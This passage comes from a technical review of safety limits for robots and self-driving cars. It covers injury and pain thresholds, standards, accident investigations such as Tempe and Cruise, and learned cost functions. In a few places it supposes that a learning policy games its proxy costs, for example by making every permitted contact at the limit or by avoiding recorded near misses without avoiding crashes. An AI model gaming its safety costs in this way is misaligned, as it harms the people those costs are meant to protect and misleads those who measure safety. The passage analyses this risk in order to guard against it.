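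The same detector made no difference in fast, blunt impacts. Contact between the arm and the dummy's head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the motors couldn't remove the arm's energy in that time, even when an accelerometer triggered the reaction almost instantly. A safety filter that reacts only after contact can therefore protect someone from slow crushing, but protecting them from a blow requires limiting the arm's speed beforehand. Padding also helps with blows because it softens the contact.

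### Edges, angles and held tools

The spring model leaves out the shape of the striking object. A flat palm and the corner of a metal sheet may strike with the same mass and speed, but the corner concentrates its energy on a much smaller area of skin.

Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, used two pendulums to test contact with edged objects. One carried part of a pig's front foot, as a substitute for a human hand or finger, and could swing back like an arm. The other represented a robot with an effective mass of 1.4 to 9.5 kilograms and struck at 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second. Its tip was a wedge, an edge or a 1.6-millimetre-thick aluminium sheet, which hit at an angle and slid along the skin. In 1,080 trials, they recorded 107 skin cuts, 50 abrasions and seven tendon injuries.

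For the heavier of the two arm models, they found no cuts or abrasions below energies that depended on the shape of the tip. The last column converts these energies into speeds for a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, using v = √(2E/m).

| Tip | Energy below which no cuts or abrasions appeared (joules) | Speed of a 4 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.68 | 1.16 |
| Sheet | 1.10 | 0.74 |
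| Edge | 0.78 | 0.62 |

So changing only the shape of the part that makes contact nearly halves the permissible speed. Injuries were also more common at the steeper angle, occurring in 19% of trials at 70 degrees to the surface and 11% at 45 degrees. The tolerable energy was more than twice as high in sliding contacts as in earlier tests of head-on impacts. A robot that might hit someone's hand head-on would therefore have to stay at least 30% below the speeds in the table.

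The threshold for the edge is doubtful because the tests hardly went below it. The lightest edge pendulum at the lowest speed had an energy of about 0.72 joules, and Kirschner and colleagues say weaker impacts are needed to verify the threshold. They set most of their proposed limits at the fifth percentile of the energies that caused an injury, so impacts below those limits could still occasionally cause injury. They also expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin.

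Energy is better for estimating the level at which injuries start than for predicting whether a particular contact will cause one. In the trials at 70 degrees, half of the harmless contacts had energies above 4.7 joules, while a quarter of the minor injuries happened below 3.9 joules. Force was even less informative. Kirschner and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in the force measurements, possibly because contact was so brief, and left them out of their analysis. Their sensor recorded force 300 times a second, so an impact as short as those on the dummy's head would have produced only two or three readings.

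A low speed limit can give almost no protection when a robot holds a sharp tool. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, mounted knives, scissors, a scalpel and a screwdriver on a robot arm. In one test the arm drove a kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that ISO 10218 recommended for work near people. When the robot did not react to the contact, the blade went in 35 millimetres at a force of 220 newtons, a third of the force needed to break the upper jaw. Stabbing develops more slowly than a blunt blow, so the robot has more time to detect the contact and stop.

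### Limits based on pain

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, bases its limits on the onset of pain, because fractures and deep cuts are too severe a threshold for everyday contact at work. Some of these limits come from a University of Mainz study, whose final report is Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They pressed a probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until it hurt, and measured the pressure with a film on the probe's tip. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports large differences between people.

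*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations*, a later study of the same question, shows the spread more clearly. At the first body point it lists, the median pressure at the onset of pain was 38 newtons per square centimetre. One person in 20 felt pain at about 7 or less, and one in 20 felt none until about 104. Contact at the median pressure would hurt half of the people tested. To spare 95% of them, the limit would have to be about a fifth of the median. If the contact area stays the same, pressure in the spring model is proportional to speed, so the robot would also have to move at about a fifth of the speed.

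In tests that simulated robot collisions with 90 Korean men, the average pain threshold also varied by body region, from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. So at most sites, a limit on force or pressure can be right for only some people.

The Mainz figures were still a clear improvement on the earlier limits, which, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, came from literature reviews and scattered laboratory tests. But the Mainz figures covered only *quasi-static* contact, where a robot presses or clamps a body part, and not *transient* contact, a brief blow after which the body part can move away. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has run its own pain studies for both kinds of contact. It describes most of the limits in the first edition of ISO/TS 15066 as provisional (Fraunhofer IFF, 2019). Another clinical trial, *Evaluation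 of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations*, also aimed to fill the gap for transient contact.

Testing healthy working adults makes sense for a factory standard, but the results are a poor guide for robots in homes. Haddadin and colleagues also warn that bone data from adult cadavers do not apply to children or elderly people. The scope that ISO (2025) gives for Part 2 of ISO 10218 appears to exclude places where the public has access, so the standard can fairly be defended as not meant for these groups. That defence does not support copying its limits into the cost function of a household robot.

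KAN (2014), a German commission on occupational safety standards, argued that standards should classify injuries by the physical stress on the body, not by the pain it produces. It also reported that researchers had found no physical variable that gave useful limits for every kind of strain and every part of the body. In DGUV's view, contacts at this level are unpleasant rather than injurious, and pain gives inspectors something to test against.

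The two positions differ less than they seem to, because pain studies produce limits on force and pressure. A pain limit is cautious if pain starts before injury, as it usually should under slow pressure from a blunt surface. But a sharp blade can cut at a force that would be barely noticeable from a flat hand.

### How the standards apply these limits

Engineers use two main methods to keep people safe beside a moving robot. One, *speed-and-separation monitoring*, prevents contact. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that person can reach it. The required distance covers how far the person and the robot each travel while the robot reacts and brakes, plus a margin for sensor error.

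Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25, so the robot has to start reacting when they are at least 0.89 metres apart to avoid contact. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and brakes equally hard, the distance is 1.92 metres. A fixed half-metre circle around each person is too small in both cases.

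*Power-and-force limiting* allows contact, but the robot's speed or posture must keep that contact within the limits for the body parts it could touch. An engineer can use the spring model to convert those limits into speeds and check the result by taking measurements on the finished installation.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 brought the requirements for shared workspaces from ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard, according to The Robot Report. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including two classes of robot with different requirements for their safety functions, a maximum-force test for robots in the first class, and cybersecurity rules.

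The revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment. This fits the injury evidence. The same arm can be harmless while handing over a foam block and dangerous while holding a screwdriver, so a limit based on the arm alone cannot be right for both.

Kirschner and colleagues point out that the 2025 limits come from blunt contact and do not apply to edges or points. They also object that the test rules assume a fixed contact area, such as one square centimetre, and that force and pressure are impractical to measure in many real settings.

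### Robots that fall when they stop

Most industrial safety systems treat stopping as the safe response. Pressing a button cuts power to the motors, and the arm holds still. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so pressing the same button may make it fall on someone nearby.

A falling humanoid can also have far more energy than a walking one. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity supplies about 7.8 joules per kilogram. A humanoid moving at 1.41 metres per second, the easiest speed cap the CRAX benchmark sets for its humanoid, has about 1 joule of kinetic energy per kilogram. The usual speed formula for these tasks counts only horizontal motion, so it leaves out the vertical part of a fall.

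Existing standards do not cover this danger. A proposal for a new standard, published by ISO, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025) adds that current rules overlook people who have no training with robots.

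The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. ISO says it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, so the standard should be finished around mid-2028. It will exclude homes and other non-industrial settings, and research won't necessarily fill that gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

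### How well each proxy predicts injury

Speed is a good proxy in one fairly common situation, a blunt blow from a heavy robot to a body part that can move away. In the spring model, the force of such a blow is proportional to speed, and making the robot even heavier hardly matters. For a light robot, mass matters too. If the person is pinned, the robot's mass can matter more than its speed, and if the robot holds a blade, shape matters most. The speed caps in the benchmarks are based on how fast a learner could make each body run and don't account for any of these differences.

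Force is the better measure for broken bones and slow crushing, as long as the limit varies by body region. It is a weaker guide to cuts, which depend on how concentrated the force is. Kinetic energy combines mass and speed and is easy for a controller to limit, but a safe value depends on the shape of the contact and whether the person is pinned. A simple contact cost is the crudest of these proxies because it would be the same for the volunteer's harmless blow to the head and the knife in the silicone.

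Keeping a robot away from people can prevent every kind of injury by avoiding contact. The distance needed grows with the robot's speed and braking time, but a forbidden zone with a fixed radius stays the same size.

Joint limits mostly protect the machine. In the crash tests at 1 metre per second and above, the torque in the arm's joints exceeded its permitted maximum for several milliseconds, but it peaked after the force on the head had largely passed. A limit on joint torque would therefore have taken effect too late to reduce that force. More flexible joints would have protected the gears but not the head. An exception is a joint limit that keeps the elbow bent, which prevents the nearly straight posture in which a slow arm can crush someone. Haddadin and colleagues say this limit would hardly restrict normal work. It has a mechanical reason, unlike a rule that a finger joint must stay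 in the middle half of its range.

### Using the thresholds as costs

Kirschner and colleagues intend their thresholds for controllers that limit a robot's energy, but a designer could also use them in a cost function. Learning studies that do this are hard to find. In the closest example, As and colleagues trained a race car and added its kinetic energy to its cost when it touched an obstacle, but they did not relate that energy to injury.

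A cost based on injury data would need more information than most benchmark costs do. For a robot that works near people, it could be

c = max(0, ½mv² − E_max),

where m is the effective mass at the point of contact and E_max depends on the body part, the shape of whatever touches it and whether the person can move away. The cost would be zero for harmless contact and would rise with the excess energy. The simulator would also have to evaluate it at the moment of impact. Each control step for the four-legged Ant lasts 50 milliseconds, several times longer than the blows to the dummy's head, so a reading at the end of the step could miss the impact completely.

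An injury threshold applies to each contact, so the designer should limit the cost of every step, not the average cost.

Even then, the designer would need to set the limits below the published numbers, because rewarding speed pushes a policy toward making every permitted contact at the limit. Those contacts would hurt people with a low pain threshold.

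## What accident investigations and injury records show

Collision tests measure how badly a given blow or squeeze hurts someone, but not how people come to be in the way. Accident investigations cover this, and they often record whether the machine was within its limits at the time. The questions for each case below are which limit was in force, whether the machine stayed within it, what caused the harm and whether a learned policy played a part.

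As far as the records show, none of these machines was a learner maximizing reward under a cost limit, so the cases are weak evidence about whether learners game speed caps, guarded zones and similar proxies. They are better evidence about whether those proxies represent harm.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

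Uber capped its test cars at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) in the part of Tempe, Arizona, where one of them hit a pedestrian in 2018. The car stayed under the cap. Its top speed in the National Transportation Safety Board's timeline was 44.8 miles per hour, and it had slowed to 39 by the time it hit her.

Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly that braking could build up, a quantity called *jerk*, to 5 metres per second cubed. If preventing a crash required exceeding either limit, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the crash was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but it would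 not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It identified the collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay used up most of that time.

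A rough calculation from the agency's speeds shows how much the braking limits mattered by then. It ignores any delay in the brakes themselves.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 |
| Up to 7 m/s², within the jerk limit | 30 |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 |
| 9 m/s² at once, about the most the road allowed | Might just have stopped |

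The jerk limit mattered more than the one-second delay. Even without the delay, a car with the jerk limit would still have hit her at about 30 miles per hour. Limits on hard braking exist because sudden stops can hurt passengers and cause rear-end crashes, but here the limit increased the danger to the person in the road. A constrained learner with a cost of 1 for every hard-braking step would have the same incentive not to brake hard.

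The same limits would have been adequate if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both braking limits. The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

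Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

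The software that classified objects may well have been learned, but nothing in the agency's account suggests that the braking rules were. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath. Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent analysed the accident for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

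The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car needed to start braking at that moment to avoid her, but it started about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either, but it counted the software's failure to predict that she would enter the lane as a contributing factor. The software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian without accounting for a possible collision between them.

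The next safeguard to fail was a rule for what the car should do after a crash. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to stop in the outermost lane after others, including side collisions. The software misclassified this impact as a side collision, so it selected the outermost-lane stop. The car was already in that lane and should have stayed where it was, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

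The car followed its rule, but acted on false information. The rule used position in the road as a proxy for safety, which makes sense for a damaged car that might block traffic but not for a car with someone underneath it. A speed cap would not have helped unless it was close to zero, because low speed does little to protect someone who can't get away, as in the slow crushing cases from the robot-arm tests.

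The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a check on wheel rotation that nobody had designed to detect a trapped person. She was physically resisting the car's motion, which triggered the traction control and made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others. That mismatch put the car into a fault state that required an immediate stop. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

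Exponent attributes the second movement to the misjudged impact and the map error. Its findings don't indicate that a policy learned to prefer pulling over because of a reward.

### A school zone and a school bus

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

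The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. The agency's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have reached 17 by accelerating gently from 15 at the boundary, so it may have stayed within both limits. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the preliminary account doesn't include that finding.

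The risk of a child running out did not fall where the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, the regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, as well as whether it followed posted limits. The regulator is right to separate these questions, because a car can obey the speed limit and still be going too fast to stop for a child its sensors can't see behind a row of vehicles.

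Waymo's own account is more favourable. According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, the company said that the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before hitting the girl, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at 14. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. But the estimate comes from the company's model and concerns the same scenario, so it seems to test how quickly a driver would brake, not whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

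Eleven days earlier, another Waymo car had broken a limit without hurting anyone. According to the NTSB, the car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Just before the car drove on, a remote human assistant had answered "No" to a query from it. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus and that there was no crash.

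The rule protects against the rare occasion when a child steps out, so most breaches will be harmless, and the lack of injuries doesn't make it a bad rule. A cost of 1 for each illegal pass would be a poor measure of the harm in any single pass, but limiting the number of passes could still prevent injuries. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a safety recall in December 2025 had not fully fixed the problem.

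The NTSB had not established a cause in either investigation when it updated *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) in April. The preliminary accounts do not show whether a learned policy chose the speed in Santa Monica. In Austin, the human assistant's answer was at least part of the explanation.

### Humanoid robots at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The boy was in pain but had no serious injury. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was performing close to children, with no clear barriers. It lists the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and does not establish the exact cause.

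*Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that the robot was running a programmed routine and that the boy had come within its reach. The boy's parents complained that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026), from a Russian state outlet. Both accounts could be true, since an operator might have started the routine. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced, but neither account suggests that a policy selected the kick to gain reward.

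None of these reports mentions a limit on speed, force or distance. A speed cap like those in the benchmarks would have made little difference, because a robot can kick while standing almost still. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) puts the robot's weight at roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joint torque at over 100 newton-metres. With the foot 65 centimetres from the hip, 100 newton-metres would produce a steady push of about 150 newtons. The force of a kick depends much more on the leg's speed at impact, which nobody appears to have measured.

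An OECD incident monitor lists two similar cases. Its summaries are AI-generated, so they are weaker evidence than an investigation. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot dancing in a shopping mall that hit a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine without detecting the child. In OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. Her family later reached a settlement with the museum's operator.

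The Urumqi and Xiangyang robots each kicked a child while performing martial arts. One child had a sore stomach and the other lost teeth. The injuries probably differed partly because the kicks hit different parts of the body, though the kicks may also have differed in speed. Keeping the audience out of reach would have prevented both injuries, without anyone needing to know the force of a kick. The planned standard for balancing robots would not require this separation at a public show.

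### A closed door with a worker inside

Industrial robots usually work inside a guarded zone, with a door interlock that normally keeps the machine from running while the door is open. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reports a case from the files of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. On 5 February 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the employee, who was hospitalized with ruptured intestines.

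The interlock used a closed door as a proxy for an empty enclosure. This works very well during normal production, because people are outside and opening the door stops the machine. During troubleshooting, someone may have a reason to be inside, and the interlock still allows the machine to run if the door is closed. A sensor inside the enclosure would have checked more directly whether anyone was there.

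The summary is only a few sentences long and does not explain why the arm moved, whether the interlock was working or whether the employee followed the site's procedures. It also gives no sign that a learned policy controlled the arm.

Delivery robots operate without such an enclosure, but the available cases are still allegations. In a lawsuit reported in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that a Starship delivery robot knocked her down at an Arizona State University garage in autumn 2023. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) adds that a New Jersey man plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a robot that he says hit him while he was cycling. Neither report establishes which limits the robots had, whether they stayed within them or whether they used learned policies.

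### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Limit or safeguard | Respected? | How the harm came about | Learned policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 45 mph cap, braking limits | Yes | Wrong predictions and a distracted operator | Not in the braking rules, as far as reported |
| San Francisco, second movement | Rule for stopping after a crash | Followed on false information | Car moved with a person underneath | None reported |
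| Santa Monica | 25 mph limit | Yes, at the crash site | Child crossed between stopped vehicles | Not established |
| Austin | Stop for a school bus | No | No injury | Not established |
| Urumqi | None reported | Does not apply | Child within reach of a kick | Not established |
| Xiangyang | None reported | Does not apply | Robot kicked a child during a show | Not established |
| Shaanxi | None reported | Does not apply | Robot did not detect a child | Not established |
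| OSHA case | Interlocked door | Door closed | Worker inside the enclosure | None reported |
| Delivery robots (allegations) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In Tempe, in Santa Monica and probably in the OSHA case, someone was hurt while the machine complied with its limit. Uber's cap was too high for a car that couldn't predict a pedestrian's path, and the interlock in the OSHA case monitored a door instead of detecting people. It is too early to judge the limit in Santa Monica, where braking seems to have prevented a worse injury.

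The San Francisco and OSHA cases both involve a rule that worked in normal operation but failed during recovery or maintenance. A simulated benchmark is unlikely to reveal this kind of failure because an episode usually ends or continues after something goes wrong. To learn what to do when a person is under the vehicle, a policy would need training episodes that start in that situation and assign a cost to moving.

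The failure to recognize a person matters most for constrained learning. A simulator can calculate a cost from a person's true distance, but a real machine has to estimate that distance from its sensors. If a designer had given the Cruise car a cost for every step spent moving within half a metre of a detected pedestrian, that cost would have been zero while the car dragged the woman, because the software was not tracking a pedestrian under the car.

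In the harm bound, a missed person adds to e, the harm that can occur when the cost is zero. The designer could lower e by adding a cost that doesn't depend on recognizing people, such as one for moving after any unexplained impact. This would also penalize many harmless movements, but a car that stays still unnecessarily after a collision is usually a smaller problem than one that drives on.

### Why counts of accidents need a denominator

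A list of accidents doesn't show how dangerous a machine is unless it also includes how much the machine was used. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash gives some of the figures needed. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles in total.

Those 560,000 miles were far too few to establish a low risk of death. If no deaths occur in n miles, the death rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. For 560,000 miles, that is about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, while the US average is a little over one. Even with no deaths on this route, the car could therefore have been several hundred times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Ruling out a rate above the US average would take roughly 250 million miles without a death, and more if a single death occurred.

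Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be estimated sooner, but it may not reflect the risk of serious crashes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, including 25 rear-end crashes. In two more, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalized it. None involved a test car hitting a person. Someone using this record to predict the next serious crash would probably have worried about rear-end collisions and might have favoured gentler braking.

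Measures of crash severity can also miss harm to people outside the car. A common measure of serious crashes counts those in which an airbag inflated, but airbags protect occupants. The Volvo's airbags did not inflate in Tempe because hitting a pedestrian slows a heavy vehicle only slightly, so this measure would have left out the pedestrian's death.

The Santa Monica investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, and the regulator's opening file lists one injury. These figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because the file includes only the incident that prompted the investigation, and the cars may cover very different distances. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need to match the streets and times of day, since a mile past a school at drop-off time carries different risks from a mile on an empty road at night.

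Workplace injury rates should be calculated per hour that people spend near robots, separately for production and maintenance. If maintenance took up 2% of those hours but accounted for half of the injuries, to use made-up numbers, the risk per hour would be 49 times as high during maintenance as during production. The overall injury rate could look low even if the safeguards hardly worked for the people who repair the machines. A single OSHA case can show that maintenance accidents happen, but not how often.

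### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Because serious crashes are rare, engineers often count near misses instead. A standard measure is *time to collision*, which is the distance between two road users on a collision course divided by their closing speed. If a car is 20 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. A safety analyst might count every moment below 1.5 seconds as a near miss, and a designer could use the same threshold to define an indicator cost.

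Time to collision accounts for both speed and distance, so it is more informative than a fixed half-metre circle. But it leaves out how severe a collision would be, and it depends on a prediction of whether two paths will cross.

In the Tempe crash, the car's distance and speed 3.9 seconds before impact give a time to collision of about 3.7 seconds, which was long enough to stop. But the software predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, so it calculated no collision course and therefore no time to collision. A cost based on those predictions would have stayed at zero until it was almost too late to brake.

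In San Francisco, the pedestrian had already crossed the Cruise car's lane when the Nissan hit her. When she landed back in front of the Cruise car, the time to collision was about 0.8 seconds. In Santa Monica, the stopped vehicles probably hid the girl until shortly before the crash. If the Waymo braked at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have taken about 0.7 seconds. In neither case would the time to collision have fallen gradually from a safe value to a dangerous one, as it does when a car closes in on slower traffic. A learner that kept its time to collision with every visible road user above a threshold could still drive too fast past a row of parked cars.

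These crashes don't prove that near misses are a bad predictor. Testing that would require counting near misses for many drivers or road junctions, then checking whether, after allowing for traffic, those with more near misses went on to have more crashes. The test should also treat each type of crash separately, because frequent near misses with the car in front could predict rear-end crashes well without predicting collisions with pedestrians. Researchers would have to repeat the test for a learned policy after training, because a policy that had learned to avoid low times to collision might have far fewer recorded near misses without proportionally fewer crashes.

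### The accidents that leave no report

Accident files leave out the injuries that a limit prevented. If Uber's speed cap ever gave an operator enough time to avoid hitting someone, investigators had no crash to examine. If a safeguard prevents 990 out of 1,000 injuries, all ten that remain could appear in the records as harm that occurred while the machine stayed within its limit.

A high share of accidents within the limit is also to be expected when machines usually obey it. Suppose a machine spends 99% of its time within a speed cap, and an injury is ten times as likely in any given minute above the cap as in one below it. The share of injuries that happen within the cap is then

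0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.91.

About nine in ten injuries would happen at permitted speeds, even though exceeding the cap is much more dangerous. The cases in the table can therefore show that a limit doesn't guarantee safety, and sometimes why, but we can't use them to estimate how much harm the limit prevents.

Publicity and novelty also affect which accidents become known. A video of a robot in a clown wig kicking a child spreads around the world, while a factory injury may be recorded in only a few sentences in a government file. Investigators pay particular attention to new technology. Federal investigators examined the Austin bus incident even though no one was injured and five other vehicles had passed the same stopped bus.

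The contents of an accident record depend on who supplies the information. By the morning after the San Francisco accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm whose report Cruise filed. In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. The video Cruise showed to the media stopped before its car hit her. A record based on that video would have included only the Nissan's collision and missed the failure of Cruise's safeguard.

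To estimate how a limit affects injuries, researchers would need to compare similar machines with and without it. They would have to count the hours each machine spends near people and the injuries it causes, without relying on the machine to detect those injuries. The comparison would have to cover repairs and recovery as well as normal operation.

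## Whether constraints learned from people represent harm better

People set the limits in these benchmarks and accidents by hand, and several of those limits did not cover the relevant danger. This supports the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues replied in 2019 that designers can learn costs from human data. They also conjectured that a learned cost is easier to reuse than a learned reward, because what a robot learns about assembling one product may not help it assemble another, but a rule against striking people applies to both.

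To test whether a learned cost represents harm, researchers need labels from people judging danger or from injury records. In most robot experiments so far, a program produced the labels by looking up the benchmark's own cost. Such experiments can show that a method recovers a hidden speed cap or forbidden zone, but not that the cap or zone represents harm.

### Labelling stretches of behaviour

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces a method called RLSF. The method divides an episode into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every step then gets its segment's label. A neural network trained on these labels gives a step a cost of 1 if similar steps appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. To save the evaluator effort, RLSF shows only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar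 states.

Long segments make the learned cost too cautious. Suppose every episode starts in a doorway, and 60% of the labelled episodes include a violation somewhere. The doorway then appears in unsafe episodes more often than in safe ones, so the method treats it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that with enough accurate labels, the method errs only by treating safe states as unsafe, and a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof doesn't cover mistaken labels. If evaluators judged single steps and overlooked some danger more than half the time, the method would give that danger a cost of zero.

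The method worked well on simulated tasks. In Point Goal, with a cost limit of 40, it reached an average reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1. The best run of a Lagrangian method with access to the true cost reached 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. But a script generated all the labels from the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues call for experiments with real people.

People would also struggle to provide these labels. Point Goal needed one for every step of about 7,900 episodes, or 7.9 million labels, which would take roughly 2,200 hours at one per second. The velocity tasks needed only one label per episode, about 4,100 of them for HalfCheetah, but a person watching a video could hardly tell whether a runner had briefly exceeded its speed cap. They would more likely label what looked dangerous, which might be a better guide to harm, but the experiment did not test that.

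Chirra and colleagues also tested reuse by training a four-legged robot, Doggo, with a cost they had learned from the much simpler Point robot. In the Goal task, Doggo stayed within the limit and earned a reward of 1.20, compared with 1.45 under the true cost. This only partly supports the conjecture about reuse, because the task stayed the same. To make the learned cost fit a different body, they also left out the robot's own speed and acceleration, so a speed cap could not transfer this way.

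### Comparing episodes

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to label each step. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn both the cost and the limit from such comparisons, plus a label that says whether each episode was safe overall. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives every episode τ a score Ĉ(τ) and assumes that

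P(τ₁ is preferred to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to match the answers, with safe episodes at or below zero and unsafe ones above it. The learned constraint is that the average score must not exceed zero.

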